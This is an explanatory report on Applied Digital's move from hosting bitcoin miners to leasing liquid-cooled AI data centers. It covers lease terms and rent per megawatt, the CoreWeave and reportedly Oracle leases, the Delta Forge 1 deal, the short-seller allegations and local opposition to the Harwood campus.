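# Applied Digital's move from bitcoin-mining hosting to leasing AI data centers, and the Delta Forge 1 lease

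## What a data center landlord sells and how it is measured

Applied Digital (2026), a Dallas company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), announced on 23 April that it had leased out 300 megawatts of capacity at Delta Forge 1, a campus under construction in Louisiana. The tenant, a large American technology company that Applied Digital did not name, is to pay about $7.5 billion over roughly 15 years.

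A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Applied Digital dates from 2021 and began by renting powered space to bitcoin miners, but AI tenants now bring in most of its revenue. In both businesses it has been a landlord whose customers rent space to run their own machines. Data center leases measure that space by electrical power, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts), rather than by floor area as office leases do. One campus can have two quite different megawatt figures, and one lease can have several different dollar figures.

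### Landlord and tenant

A data center landlord starts with land that has, or can get, a large grid connection. In Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, management calls securing that power ahead of demand the principal constraint on new capacity. The company then puts up a building and equips it with power distribution gear, backup generators and a cooling plant. According to Data Center Frontier's trade-press article *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model*, the bundle spares large customers much of the work of assembling these pieces. Those customers are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale, such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

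The tenant supplies all the computing equipment, including the chips, servers and network. For AI, the chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive and lose value quickly once a faster generation arrives. MarketBeat, an investor website, considers this arrangement an advantage for the landlord because the tenant bears that loss. CoreWeave, one of Applied Digital's tenants, buys GPUs, installs them in rented buildings and sells the use of them. Applied Digital also had a cloud business of this kind, which it moved into a separate listed company, ChronoScale, in May 2026. It still owns about 96% of ChronoScale.

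The landlord is only partly protected. A building designed for one generation of machines may not suit the next, and Applied Digital warns that its power and cooling systems are difficult and expensive to upgrade. During the lease, the tenant bears most of this risk because it owes rent either way. When the lease ends, the landlord has to find a tenant for a 15-year-old building.

The landlord also has to keep the data center running. Its contracts set service levels, and if power or cooling falls short, the tenant can claim credits against rent or, in certain cases of repeated failure, end the agreement. Tenants generally repay the landlord for the electricity they use, so the rent pays for capacity.

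### Why AI needs a different building

Ordinary data centers hold servers for things like websites, company databases and storage. The servers sit in tall cabinets called racks, and fans push cooled air past them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs working on one problem and constantly exchanging data, so engineers pack them close together to keep the connections short. A rack of GPUs can draw many times the power of a rack of ordinary servers, and almost all of that power turns into heat in the same small space.

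Air removes heat poorly. A liter of water absorbs more than three thousand times as much heat per degree of warming as a liter of air. Builders of AI data centers therefore bring liquid to the machines, and in direct-to-chip cooling they pump it through metal plates fixed to the processors. Data Center Frontier places Applied Digital's first AI building, a 100 MW facility in Ellendale, North Dakota, among a limited number that use this method at that scale. The company recirculates the liquid in a closed loop instead of letting it evaporate. Near-zero water use is a design goal for its campuses, not a measured result.

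Pipes, pumps and heavy electrical distribution are expensive to add after a data center is built. Applied Digital argues that the newest chips need more power per rack than most older data centers can support. The company has an interest in saying so because it builds new ones, but the engineering behind the argument is sound enough, and it explains why a hyperscaler would sign a lease on a building that does not exist yet.

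### Two kinds of megawatt

The Delta Forge 1 lease covers 300 MW of critical IT load, which is the power available to the tenant's computers and the basis for the rent. The 430 MW figure in headlines about the same campus is utility power, the total the site can draw from the grid. When it broke ground in January, Applied Digital (2026) said the 430 MW of utility power would enable "up to 300 MW of critical IT load" in two buildings of 150 MW each.

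The other 130 MW covers cooling, electrical losses in transformers and other equipment, and a reserve. Applied Digital gave no breakdown. Engineers measure a data center's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a running site has consumed, usually over a year, divided by the energy its computing equipment has consumed. This can't be calculated for Delta Forge 1, which has not yet used any energy for computing. Dividing 430 MW by 300 MW gives 1.43, but this doesn't measure efficiency, because 430 MW is the most the campus can draw and has to be enough for the hottest afternoon of a Louisiana summer.

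Chowdhry (2026), in *Applied Digital*, gives the same numbers, 300 MW of critical IT load on about 430 MW of utility power, for Polaris Forge 3, a second campus the company is building in North Dakota. This supports reading them as planning figures, because measured efficiencies in two such different climates would be unlikely to match so closely.

Confusing utility power with critical IT load would overstate how much capacity Applied Digital has left to lease, both at Delta Forge 1 and at future sites. The Delta Forge 1 tenant has leased all 300 MW of the critical IT load planned so far, so the other 130 MW of utility power is not available to rent, and leasing more would require an expansion. Applied Digital measures its signed leases in critical IT load but its active pipeline of future sites, over 3,000 MW, in utility power. At the Delta Forge 1 ratio, 3,000 MW of utility power would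 provide about 2,100 MW that a tenant could rent.

### What a lease binds the tenant to

Applied Digital's AI leases are take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes rent for the capacity it has reserved even if it uses none of it. The leases are also non-cancellable. Applied Digital says a tenant that ended its lease for convenience would have to pay the full remaining value of the contract.

Some tenants may terminate their leases if construction runs significantly late, and tenants may also claim damages or penalties. The key date is ready for service, when Applied Digital hands over a building, or a phase of one, that can run the tenant's machines. In its results of 27 July, for example, Applied Digital (2026) reported that it had delivered the first 75 MW of a 150 MW building at Polaris Forge 1, its Ellendale campus, on 30 June. The company starts to record rent only when the space is ready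 for its intended use and the tenant takes possession, so a lease signed in 2026 for a building due in 2027 adds no recorded rent before the handover.

The base term of a lease is its first, binding period, which lasts 15 years in most of these contracts. The tenant then typically has three options to renew for five years each, so it can leave after 15 years or stay for up to 30. The landlord cannot count on the renewal years, but announcements often give a second, larger total that includes them. For Polaris Forge 3, Chowdhry reports $7.5 billion over the base term and about $18.2 billion if the tenant uses every option.

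Those two totals also imply that rent is higher in the later years. The second 15 years would bring in $10.7 billion, about 43% more than the first 15. A steady increase of about 2.4% a year would produce that difference, but so could a single jump at renewal, so the 2.4% rate is an inference and not a known lease term.

The value of a 15-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, which is why the term "investment grade" appears so often. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Investment grade means a rating of BBB- or better from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's, and indicates a low expected risk of default. Applied Digital calls the Delta Forge 1 tenant "high investment-grade", which doesn't correspond to a specific rating on either scale. The company hasn't published the tenant's name or rating, so outsiders can't look the rating up.

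### Comparing rents

Leases differ in length and size, so their headline totals are hard to compare. One formula puts them on a common footing:

average rent per MW per year = base-term revenue ÷ (years × MW)

Here MW means critical IT load, and the revenue excludes renewals. For Delta Forge 1, the calculation is $7.5 billion ÷ (15 years × 300 MW), or about $1.67 million per MW per year.

Leases with similar total values can differ in annual rent per megawatt because their lengths and capacities differ. In June 2026, Applied Digital signed a 15-year, 210 MW lease at another campus, Delta Forge 2, for about $5.2 billion, or $1.65 million per MW per year. In November it signed an 18-year, 150 MW lease for about $5.4 billion, or $2 million per MW per year, according to Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*. Some of that difference may come from the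 longer term rather than a better price. If rent rises each year, a longer lease has a higher average rent even when it starts at the same level.

Accounting rules require Applied Digital to spread fixed rent evenly over the lease, even if the tenant's payments start low and rise, so the rent it records should be close to the average given by the formula. From March to May 2026, with the first 100 MW building at Polaris Forge 1 in full operation, the company recorded base rent of $44.1 million, or $1.76 million per MW at an annual rate. The formula gives $1.83 million per MW for the whole campus, based on $11 billion over 15 years for 400 MW. The two figures are within 4% of each other, which is good agreement given that the $11 billion is a rounded total for several leases.

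### Rent, fit-out and net operating income

Applied Digital's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so "fiscal 2026" ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Its fourth quarter (March to May) includes the Delta Forge 1 lease. The 75 MW handover of 30 June 2026 falls in fiscal 2027. Expected delivery dates use calendar years, so "the first half of 2027" means January to June.

The AI business earned its first revenue in fiscal 2026, $385.3 million in all, and most of it was not rent. The largest part came from tenant fit-out, in which the landlord buys and installs equipment on the tenant's behalf and bills it for the cost plus an agreed markup. Figures from Applied Digital show how differently the three streams behave:

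| Fiscal 2026, AI business | What the tenant pays for | Revenue | Direct cost, before depreciation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rent | Use of the capacity | $99.8 million | $9.4 million | $90.4 million |
| Tenant recoveries | Power and other costs passed on | $14.9 million | $14.9 million | None |
| Tenant fit-out | Equipment and its installation | $270.6 million | $258.1 million | $12.5 million |

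Fit-out brought in nearly three times as much revenue as rent but about a seventh as much profit. Fit-out revenue also ends when the installation is finished, while rent continues for the length of the lease. The company's total revenue rose 167% in fiscal 2026, to $611.3 million, and fit-out supplied about 70% of the increase.

The $90.4 million in the first row is what Applied Digital calls net operating income (NOI), which is base rent minus property operating costs, property tax and insurance. It came to 91% of base rent, but that figure comes from a single building in its first months of operation. Property companies commonly use a measure like NOI to show what their buildings earn regardless of how they were financed. It has no standard definition, and Applied Digital cautions that other companies may calculate theirs differently.

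NOI excludes interest, building depreciation and head-office expenses, so it can be much higher than profit. Interest and depreciation are heavy costs for a company that borrows to build. Applied Digital's head-office expenses reached $332.1 million in fiscal 2026, more than half of it in share awards, and the company had a net loss to common shareholders of $250.3 million that year.

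## Renting space to bitcoin miners, 2021 to 2024

Applied Digital began in 2001 as Reel Staff, a Nevada firm set up to supply staff to film and television producers, according to the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing (Applied Digital, 2022). Under later names it worked on air-travel safety, plasma-based air purifiers and packaged produce, and it stopped operating in 2014. Management revived the shell company in December 2020, chose cryptocurrency mining as its new business and renamed it Applied Blockchain in 2021. The prospectus gives two different dates for the name change, 25 March and 7 April.

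Mining is how a network such as Bitcoin adds transactions to its public ledger. Computers around the world compete to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error, and the first to solve it receives new coins. The computers use electricity constantly, so a miner with cheap power has a large advantage.

The company first mined cryptocurrency for itself, mainly Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. From June 2021 it kept its machines with Coinmint, a hosting company. China was shutting down its mining industry that year, and management expected much of the displaced demand for powered space to move to the United States. Management also concluded that owning buildings would bring steadier income than owning machines. The company began selling its machines in December 2021 and stopped mining on 9 March 2022.

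The shares moved from an over-the-counter market to Nasdaq on 13 April 2022, when the company sold $40 million of new stock at $5 a share. It had hoped to raise $60 million at $16.54 to $20.54 a share, according to Renaissance Capital (2022), which follows new listings. The $5 price was less than half the previous day's close of $10.20, adjusted for a one-for-six reverse split.

Stockholders approved the name Applied Digital on 10 November 2022. The company dated the legal change to 14 November in a regulatory filing, but its press release gives 17 November (Applied Digital, 2022). In the release, the company said the new name better suited a business whose customers need large amounts of computing power for more than blockchains.

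### How a hosting contract earns money

A bitcoin-mining host first needs a large supply of cheap electricity. For its first site, in Jamestown, North Dakota, Applied Digital secured 100 MW of power from a utility for five years at a capped price. Customers had signed up for all 100 MW before construction began.

Bitcoin miners need only a simple building. Fans can cool their machines, and a miner that loses power for an hour loses an hour's income but no half-finished work, so it has little reason to pay for backup generators. Applied Digital used prefabricated structures and estimated in the prospectus that capacity cost about $350,000 per megawatt to build. The Delta Forge 1 tenant will pay nearly five times that per megawatt in annual rent.

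Customers bring their own machines, and Applied Digital houses, powers and maintains them for a fee. Based on the contracts it had in 2022, the company calculated that 100 MW would bring in about $49 million a year and cost about $37 million in power, operations and maintenance. That would leave $12 million a year, enough to pay back the $35 million building in about three years, not counting head-office costs, interest and tax. If the machines ran all year, they would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, so the company would charge about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and spend about 4.2 cents. The company offered these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

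Bitmain, a maker of mining machines, took 45% of the power at Jamestown, JointHash took 40% and F2Pool took the remaining 15%. Their hosting fees varied with the cost of the power they used, and F2Pool also owed a monthly minimum. A fourth customer, Hashing, agreed to a flat monthly fee. Applied Digital describes its hosting contracts in general as long-term and fixed-rate. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said in July 2026 that the company is paid for the capacity it provides to customers, whatever the price of bitcoin, "as long as they are mining".

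That condition makes hosting weaker than a take-or-pay lease. JointHash and Bitmain could withdraw some or all of their machines by paying a termination fee that depended on the equipment and its forecast energy use. In its annual report for the year to May 2023, Applied Digital warned that its mining customers could end their services at any time, subject to notice and certain other provisions.

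### The risks a landlord keeps

Applied Digital doesn't own the bitcoin its customers mine, so a fall in bitcoin's price doesn't directly cost it anything. But it does have to deliver power, and during an outage it has no working capacity to bill for while it still has to pay wages and loans. Ellendale, its second North Dakota site, had such outages.

Power prices are a separate risk, which differs between the two North Dakota sites. Jamestown has a fixed rate under a long-term contract, while the rate in Ellendale's 180 MW agreement varies with the market. A landlord that has promised its customers a fixed rate must absorb any increase. Based on the 2022 figures, an increase of one cent per kilowatt-hour would eliminate nearly three quarters of the landlord's margin. If the landlord passes the increase on, it protects its margin but makes mining less profitable for its customers.

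The largest risk is that a customer can't pay. Miners earn bitcoin but owe dollars, so a deep fall in bitcoin's price can ruin them. Because it hurts all miners at once, a hosting company that loses a customer in a slump has to look for a replacement among other struggling miners. Applied Digital reduced this risk by collecting payment early. In the year to May 2023, it received $100.1 million for hosting it still had to provide. These prepayments were a main reason its operations generated cash even though it made a loss that year.

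Some customers were also shareholders. GMR, the parent of JointHash, held more than 5% of the stock, and Bitmain had also invested. Their backing helped the new company fill its first building, but part of the early demand therefore came from investors with a stake in its success.

### Jamestown, Ellendale and Garden City

Construction at Jamestown began in September 2021, and the first 55 MW came online on 2 February 2022. Hosting lost money at first. In the quarter to the end of February, which included less than a month of operation, revenue was $1.0 million and costs were $2.1 million, according to accounts reproduced by the filings database CapEdge. On 19 September 2022, the company announced the start of work on the 180 MW site at Ellendale, according to Applied Digital's *Press Releases*.

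Capacity grew much more slowly than planned. The prospectus set targets of 800 MW online by May 2023, 1,800 MW a year later and 5,000 MW within five years. The company had about 185 MW online at the end of May 2023 and added another 100 MW over the next two months.

The third site was at Garden City, Texas, beside a wind farm. Applied Digital financed a building there with a loan of up to $15 million at 6.15%. In the summer of 2023, it still had another 200 MW to energize for customers who had already signed contracts. It sold the site within a year and recorded a $24.6 million gain on the sale in fiscal 2025. Applied Digital (2024) listed only Jamestown and Ellendale as of 19 July 2024, with about 286 MW between them.

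Applied Digital gave up its own mining in 2022 but has continued to host miners, although it is often described as having left mining. Both North Dakota hosting sites were running at full capacity in May 2026, and one of them, Ellendale, now also has an AI campus. In the quarter to May 2026, Applied Digital earned $12.5 million of segment profit from its 286 MW of hosting capacity, on revenue of $37.3 million and assets of $113.8 million. That is an annualized return on assets of about 44%, which management calls the highest in the company.

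The return is based on segment profit, which leaves out interest and most head-office costs. The asset figure is net of depreciation, so the return can rise simply because the buildings get older. It did not rise from the previous quarter, when Applied Digital reported nearly $14 million of profit on $120 million of net assets, an annualized return of about 47%.

Mining hosting revenue in the latest quarter works out at $520,000 per MW per year, little changed from the $490,000 in the 2022 prospectus. Its share of the company's revenue fell from about 87% in February 2024 to about 14% in the quarter to May 2026 because the AI business outgrew it. Mining hosting also seems to have fewer customers. Four miners had contracts of three to five years in July 2024, but two years later Cummins spoke of "our customer" in the singular.

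### High-performance computing and a GPU cloud

High-performance computing (HPC) is work that needs many powerful processors at once, including AI training. In the 2022 prospectus, management had mentioned AI as a possible use for its sites. It argued that power had become scarce, especially at sites that could supply more than 100 MW. A company that already knew how to find large grid connections in rural North Dakota could offer them to customers who would pay more than miners.

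The mining buildings were of little use for high-performance computing (HPC). In December 2022 Applied Digital announced a separate 5 MW building for GPUs beside the Jamestown mining site, and later enlarged the building to 9 MW. The company began testing there in early 2023 and planned up to 200 MW of HPC hosting at existing and future sites. It could reuse the land, the grid connection and its experience of building quickly, but it needed new cooling and had to redo most of the electrical design.

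At the same time, Applied Digital started a cloud business, Sai Computing, to rent out GPUs that it would own or lease. It launched the business on 15 May 2023. The next day it announced a first customer, with a contract worth up to $180 million over 24 months, and on 23 June it announced a second, with a contract worth up to $460 million over 36 months. It ordered more than 26,000 GPUs.

Applied Digital could enter AI faster through a cloud business than through construction, because it could place GPUs in other companies' data centers. It signed two contracts for such space while its own HPC building was unfinished. The first cloud customer agreed to a significant prepayment, and management hoped that the early contracts would raise the company's profile. However, the cloud business exposed Applied Digital to the risk of aging chips, which tenants bear when a company only leases out data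 centers.

On 31 May 2023 Applied Digital held only $29.0 million in cash, after spending $132.1 million that year, mostly on its sites and equipment deposits. A week earlier it had arranged a loan of up to $50 million at 9% from B. Riley, the investment bank that had helped to sell its shares, and had drawn $34.9 million after fees. From 27 June it sold about 7.9 million new shares on the market for $64.7 million, and it repaid B. Riley on 17 July. Management judged that the company had enough money for twelve months, but loans and share sales of this size could not pay for a large AI campus. The company later raised larger sums, including an investment from the Australian financial group Macquarie.

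### The short sellers' charges

Two critical reports appeared on 6 July 2023, after the company's share price had risen more than 800% in twelve months. Dorsey (2023), in *Problems at Applied Digital (APLD)*, accused the company of "puffery over substance" and pointed to the series of businesses it had been in before. One was a potato processor that it had bought from Cummins in 2009, in a deal that gave him control of over 60% of the votes. The other report came from Wolfpack Research, a short seller, which profits if the share price falls.

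The critics also questioned whether the company could pay for its plans. TipRanks, summarizing the two reports, described planned spending on GPUs that exceeded the company's market value, which Dorsey put at $861 million. Spending on that scale is plausible, because $861 million spread over 26,000 GPUs is about $33,000 each, a reasonable price for a top-end GPU of the time with its share of the server and network. The company had $29 million in cash, so it would have needed outside funding to buy them.

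The critics also said that insiders at the bank B. Riley held nearly half of Applied Digital's shares, according to TipRanks. Later that month, another short seller, The Friendly Bear, alleged that B. Riley controlled decisions at Applied Digital and had obtained early repayment of its loan to support its own finances, according to Dorsey's newsletter, The Bear Cave. Applied Digital did have ties to B. Riley and had warned of possible conflicts of interest in its prospectus. It repaid the loan less than two months after it began, but a borrower with fresh cash has a good reason to repay a 9% loan, so the timing doesn't establish who made the decision or why.

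Applied Digital told Benzinga that it strongly disagreed with Dorsey's conclusions, that the report contained many inaccurate and misleading claims, and that its author had never contacted the company. Shareholders then sued. According to *Applied Digital Corporation*, by Robbins LLP, a law firm that represents shareholders in such cases, the complaint alleged that the company had overstated the profitability of its hosting and its ability to become a low-cost cloud provider. It also alleged that the company's board was not independent under Nasdaq rules.

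The skeptics were largely right about the cloud business. The two 2023 contracts combined would have averaged about $243 million a year if customers had used them in full. Cloud revenue, calculated by subtracting the other businesses' revenue from the total in the company's later accounts, was about $84 million in fiscal 2025 and $72 million in fiscal 2026, when the rates the company could charge for cloud services fell. Hosting has held up much better, although its steady profits in 2026 don't show whether the company overstated hosting profits in 2023.

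### From Sai Computing to ChronoScale

In April 2025 Applied Digital announced that it planned to sell its cloud unit. It also reported quarterly revenue of $52.9 million, when analysts had expected $64.5 million, and its shares fell 30%, according to Fidelity's *Applied Digital Tumbles 30% on Revenue Miss; Plans Selling Cloud Computing Unit*. Because the two announcements came together, the fall doesn't show what investors thought of the sale. There was a good case for selling, because a landlord that also rents out GPUs competes with tenants such as CoreWeave and needs capital for chips as well as buildings.

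The outright sale did not happen. In February 2026 the unit stopped qualifying as held for sale in the accounts, and Applied Digital wrote down its assets. The write-down was the main part of a $59.7 million loss. Companies don't depreciate assets while they are held for sale, so some of that loss was probably depreciation postponed during that time. On 5 May 2026 the company combined the unit with Ekso Bionics, a listed maker of robotic exoskeletons, to form ChronoScale.

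Applied Digital had expected to own about 97% of ChronoScale, its cloud unit, but ended up with about 96%. ChronoScale has its own stock listing and can raise its own capital, but Applied Digital still includes its results in the group accounts. Applied Digital excludes those results from the adjusted figures it presents as a measure of its core business, although its shareholders still bear nearly all of the unit's gains and losses.

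## The first AI leases, 2025

Applied Digital began its first large AI building before signing a lease. It broke ground in October 2023 on a 100 MW building at Ellendale, beside its bitcoin-mining site, and secured an anchor tenant in March 2024, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota*. It signed the first leases on 28 May 2025, renting the whole building to CoreWeave. Until then, the company had an expensive, unfinished data center and no promised rent to show the lenders and investors whose money it needed.

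### CoreWeave at Ellendale

Applied Digital (2025) announced two leases with CoreWeave on 2 June, each for about 15 years and together worth about $7 billion. One was for the 100 MW building and the other for a 150 MW building that was also under construction. CoreWeave also received an option on a third building, a 150 MW site still in planning. Applied Digital left the option out of the $7 billion because it let CoreWeave reserve space without committing to pay for it.

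CoreWeave used the option within two months. In July, Applied Digital told investors that CoreWeave wanted the third building at the campus, which it had renamed Polaris Forge 1. The two companies signed the lease on 28 August. Applied Digital (2025) reported that leases at the campus now totaled 400 MW and about $11 billion, which implies roughly $4 billion for the new lease. The company expected the three buildings to be ready for service in late 2025, mid-2026 and 2027.

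CoreWeave had now leased all the capacity Applied Digital had designed for Ellendale. Applied Digital often said the site could grow to a gigawatt (1,000 MW), but the extra power was still in load studies, in which a utility works out whether the grid can supply a new customer.

A separate Applied Digital subsidiary is the landlord in each lease. The parent company guaranteed the subsidiaries' obligations, according to its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to August 2025, so CoreWeave can make a claim against the parent company if a subsidiary breaks its lease.

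Applied Digital also gave CoreWeave warrants, which are rights to buy Applied Digital shares at a fixed price. The warrant that came with the third lease covers up to 8.4 million shares at $10.75 each. Applied Digital valued the warrants it issued that quarter at $121.2 million, and this one probably accounts for most or all of that. If so, the company gave its tenant stock rights worth about 3% of the lease's expected $4 billion in revenue, a modest cost that the $4 billion figure doesn't reflect.

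### CoreWeave's credit and customers

CoreWeave calls itself "the AI Hyperscaler", and Applied Digital repeated the phrase in its announcements, but CoreWeave was much smaller than Microsoft or Google and had much weaker credit. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* gives its rating before March 2026 as BB, two steps below investment grade, and says a refinancing that month raised it to A3, well inside investment grade. The A3 rating more likely applies to the financing than to CoreWeave itself, because Stan (2026), in *Data centres demand power guarantees from Big Tech*, reports that Bloomberg still described the company as junk-rated (below investment grade) in November 2026. As part of the March changes, CoreWeave moved part of its Ellendale leases to a subsidiary and added guarantees.

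CoreWeave had much stronger customers than its credit rating suggested. Microsoft was the largest, and CoreWeave had recently agreed a $4 billion deal with OpenAI, according to CRE Daily's *CoreWeave Lease Drives $7B AI Expansion*. Its backlog of contracted work not yet delivered was $25.9 billion, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Secures $7 Billion Ellendale Data Center Lease with Applied Digital*. That was more than twice what it would owe Applied Digital over 15 years.

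The comparison makes CoreWeave look financially stronger than it was, though, because the $25.9 billion also had to cover chips, electricity, interest and space in other companies' buildings. Contracts to rent GPUs are usually much shorter than 15 years because the chips go out of date, so CoreWeave would probably have to win new customers, and buy new chips for them, several times during each take-or-pay lease.

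### Polaris Forge 2 and its unnamed tenant

On 18 August 2025, ten days before CoreWeave signed its third lease, Applied Digital announced a second AI campus, Polaris Forge 2. The site is in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people just north of Fargo. The North Dakota Monitor reported that the company planned to spend $3 billion on two buildings and had more than 900 acres under contract, which left room for expansion. It would buy power through Cass County Electric Cooperative, a utility owned by its customers.

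This time Applied Digital had a likely tenant before construction began. Converge Digest's *Applied Digital Eyes 280MW Polaris Forge 2 AI Campus in North Dakota* reported that the company said it was in advanced negotiations with an investment-grade, U.S.-based hyperscaler. A Macquarie loan for the site would come due early unless Applied Digital signed a 200 MW lease by 31 October. It announced the lease on 22 October.

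The lease covers 200 MW of critical IT load for about 15 years and is worth about $5 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. The 280 MW in earlier announcements appears to be utility power, which would make the ratio of utility power to critical IT load 1.4, close to the 1.43 at Delta Forge 1.

The tenant also holds a right of first refusal over another 800 MW, the rest of the campus's planned gigawatt. This is weaker than the option CoreWeave had at Ellendale, because an option lets the tenant claim the space when it chooses, while a right of first refusal normally applies only once the landlord is ready to lease. The tenant can then take the space or let it go to someone else. At the rent in the first lease, 800 MW would bring in another $20 billion over 15 years, but no one has committed to leasing it. The right could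 make the space harder to lease, since a rival may not want to spend months negotiating a deal that the existing tenant can take over.

Cummins said that confidentiality terms prevented him from naming the tenant, but he told CNBC that the possible tenants included Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Google, TechInformed reported. By March 2026, a news report quoted in *Update On Polaris Forge One And Two* (2026), a post on the blog The Million Dollar Way, described the campus as leased to Oracle, the database and cloud company. The cooperative that supplies the site with power then told its members the same thing. Matthys wrote in *May Paul Matthys Editorial* that Oracle had signed a 15-year lease and would control the IT staff and hardware, while Applied Digital kept control of the building.

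Applied Digital still describes the tenant only as an investment-grade hyperscaler, according to Chowdhry. Bloomberg named Oracle as one of Applied Digital's tenants in November 2026, and Oracle declined to comment. The identification is still fairly safe, because a utility preparing to serve a customer this large has good reason to know who will use the power.

Oracle is investment grade, but its rating appears to be in the lowest three steps, BBB+ to BBB-. Wisconsin requires large electricity customers rated below A- to post collateral, and Oracle said this could cost it more than $7 billion for a campus there, Stan reports. The lease still improved Applied Digital's mix of tenants, though by less than a lease with one of the highest-rated technology companies would have.

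### Objections in Harwood

Residents first got to question Applied Digital on 25 August, a week after the announcement. They asked about noise, water, jobs, utility bills and how a $3 billion project would affect the character of a small town (Dubensky, 2025, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger*). At a public hearing on 2 September, speakers also raised pollution, the distance to nearby homes and the loss of habitat for the endangered rusty patched bumblebee. Officials removed three opponents from the hearing, KFGO reported in *Harwood Mayor Blake Hankey speaks during public hearing on data center*.

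Hankey, the mayor, replied that Harwood had always allowed building that complied with state and federal law. He also supported the project because it would block development spreading north from Fargo, according to Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025). ENR's *Construction of $3B Data Center in North Dakota Spurs Annexation Battle* reported his claim that most of the opponents came from Fargo or elsewhere outside Harwood. A critic from nearby Moorhead, Minnesota, told MPR News (2025) that the company would "basically steal water", while a Harwood resident looked forward to growth and new amenities.

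Applied Digital's chief development officer, Todd Gale, said the site would use about as much water as one house, according to KVRR's *Harwood Looks at Ellendale as Example of Applied Digital AI Data Center*. That is possible if the cooling system recirculates the same liquid. But Applied Digital had not yet opened its first 100 MW building at Ellendale when Harwood was deciding, so Gale had no results from a comparable site to show residents.

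In response to the worry about bills, Matthys wrote that Applied Digital would pay in full for the new electrical infrastructure and that the cooperative could spread its fixed costs over far more electricity. The cooperative isn't neutral, since it gains from the sale. His response directly addresses who pays for the grid connection, but it doesn't settle what will happen to the price of power. Matthys put a large hospital's peak demand at 4.5 MW, and by that comparison the first phase will draw as much as about 60 large hospitals.

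He also expected 200 to 250 permanent jobs and 600 to 800 construction jobs. The site will have 192 backup generators, which is relevant to the complaints about noise and pollution. They should run mainly during tests and emergencies, but Matthys also mentioned "grid resiliency" as a purpose, which may mean running them when the wider grid is short of power.

Some residents objected to the process as well. The city council had to vote twice, and Route Fifty expected the second vote in October. Instead, the council called a special meeting for 10 September and gave final approval to rezone 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use. Beach (2025) reported that opponents pressed signs against the windows of a full city hall. One resident, Grace Brennan, complained that the council had moved the decision from a meeting with public comment to one without it. The change of date gives her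 complaint some support.

Fargo also wanted the site and voted to annex it. Hankey accused Fargo of trying to take the tax revenue. Harwood's officials argued that state law did not allow Fargo to annex land in Harwood's planning zone without written consent or an order from an administrative law judge. Fargo gave up, according to KFGO, but one of its commissioners then said that its fire department should not respond to emergencies there. This matters to a small town because the area's hazardous-materials team belongs to Fargo.

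In November 2026, Harwood voters overwhelmingly rejected a ballot measure proposing more oversight of large industrial projects, including data centers. Its supporters blamed a campaign against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The result suggests that Hankey was at least partly right about where the opposition lived, but it can't show what voters would have decided in September 2025, because construction had begun more than a year before the vote.

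### The first building starts to pay

Applied Digital delivered the first Ellendale building in two stages. CoreWeave received 50 MW in October 2025 and had the full 100 MW on 24 November, a little over two years after construction began. This met Applied Digital's fourth-quarter target.

The AI business recorded $26.3 million in revenue from June to August 2025, before CoreWeave moved in, all of it from tenant fit-out. Applied Digital records fit-out revenue as the work advances, measuring progress by the share of the expected total cost it has spent so far. If it expects a job to cost $100 million and has spent $40 million, it records 40% of the agreed price.

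Fit-out revenue follows spending on the installation, so it can make a landlord appear to grow quickly while its buildings are still empty. Applied Digital's total revenue for June to August was $64.2 million, up 84% from a year earlier, and about 90% of the increase came from fit-out.

In the next quarter, September to November, CoreWeave paid about $85 million, of which $73 million was for fit-out and $12 million was rent. The rent was low because the building was open for only part of the quarter. At the rate the building earned the following spring, CoreWeave would owe about $12 million for 50 MW from around 20 October, rising to the full 100 MW for the last week of November.

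The building's rent at full operation is about $176 million a year, so multiplying that quarter's $85 million by four, to get $340 million, overstates what the building earns in a year.

### Two tenants and $16 billion

At the end of 2025, Applied Digital had leased 600 MW for about $16 billion:

| Campus and tenant | Signed or announced | Critical IT load | Base-term revenue | Average rent per MW per year | Ready for service, as planned in 2025 |
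|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, CoreWeave, first two buildings | May 2025 | 250 MW | $7 billion | $1.87 million | Late 2025 and mid-2026 |
| Polaris Forge 1, CoreWeave, third building | August 2025 | 150 MW | $4 billion | $1.78 million | 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 2, reportedly Oracle | October 2025 | 200 MW | $5 billion | $1.67 million | 2026 to early 2027 |

CoreWeave accounted for $11 billion of the total, or about 69%. In the short term, all AI rent came from CoreWeave because the Harwood buildings would not open for about another year.

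If CoreWeave failed, Applied Digital might not lose the whole $11 billion. It would still own three modern buildings with scarce grid connections, and one of CoreWeave's customers might want to take them over. But CoreWeave would be most likely to fail when demand for AI computing was weak, which would make it hard to find a new tenant for 400 MW at the old rent.

A stronger tenant seems to pay less. The Harwood lease averages about 9% less per megawatt than the CoreWeave leases, although the totals are rounded and the two sites may differ in cost. Under the very rough assumption that a tenant pays either in full or not at all, and that an investment-grade tenant always pays, the lower rent would make sense if CoreWeave had more than a 9% chance of failing. Being able to re-lease the buildings raises that threshold, while the lower interest rates lenders charge when they trust the company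 responsible for the rent reduce it.

A tenant's credit also affects access to power. Utilities increasingly want protection in case a large project fails after they have built the grid connection, and they ask for more protection when the tenant's credit is weak. By November 2026 Applied Digital had capped its leasing to junk-rated cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Stan reports, and Cummins said he preferred 70% of the business to come from investment-grade tenants, compared with about 30% at the end of 2025.

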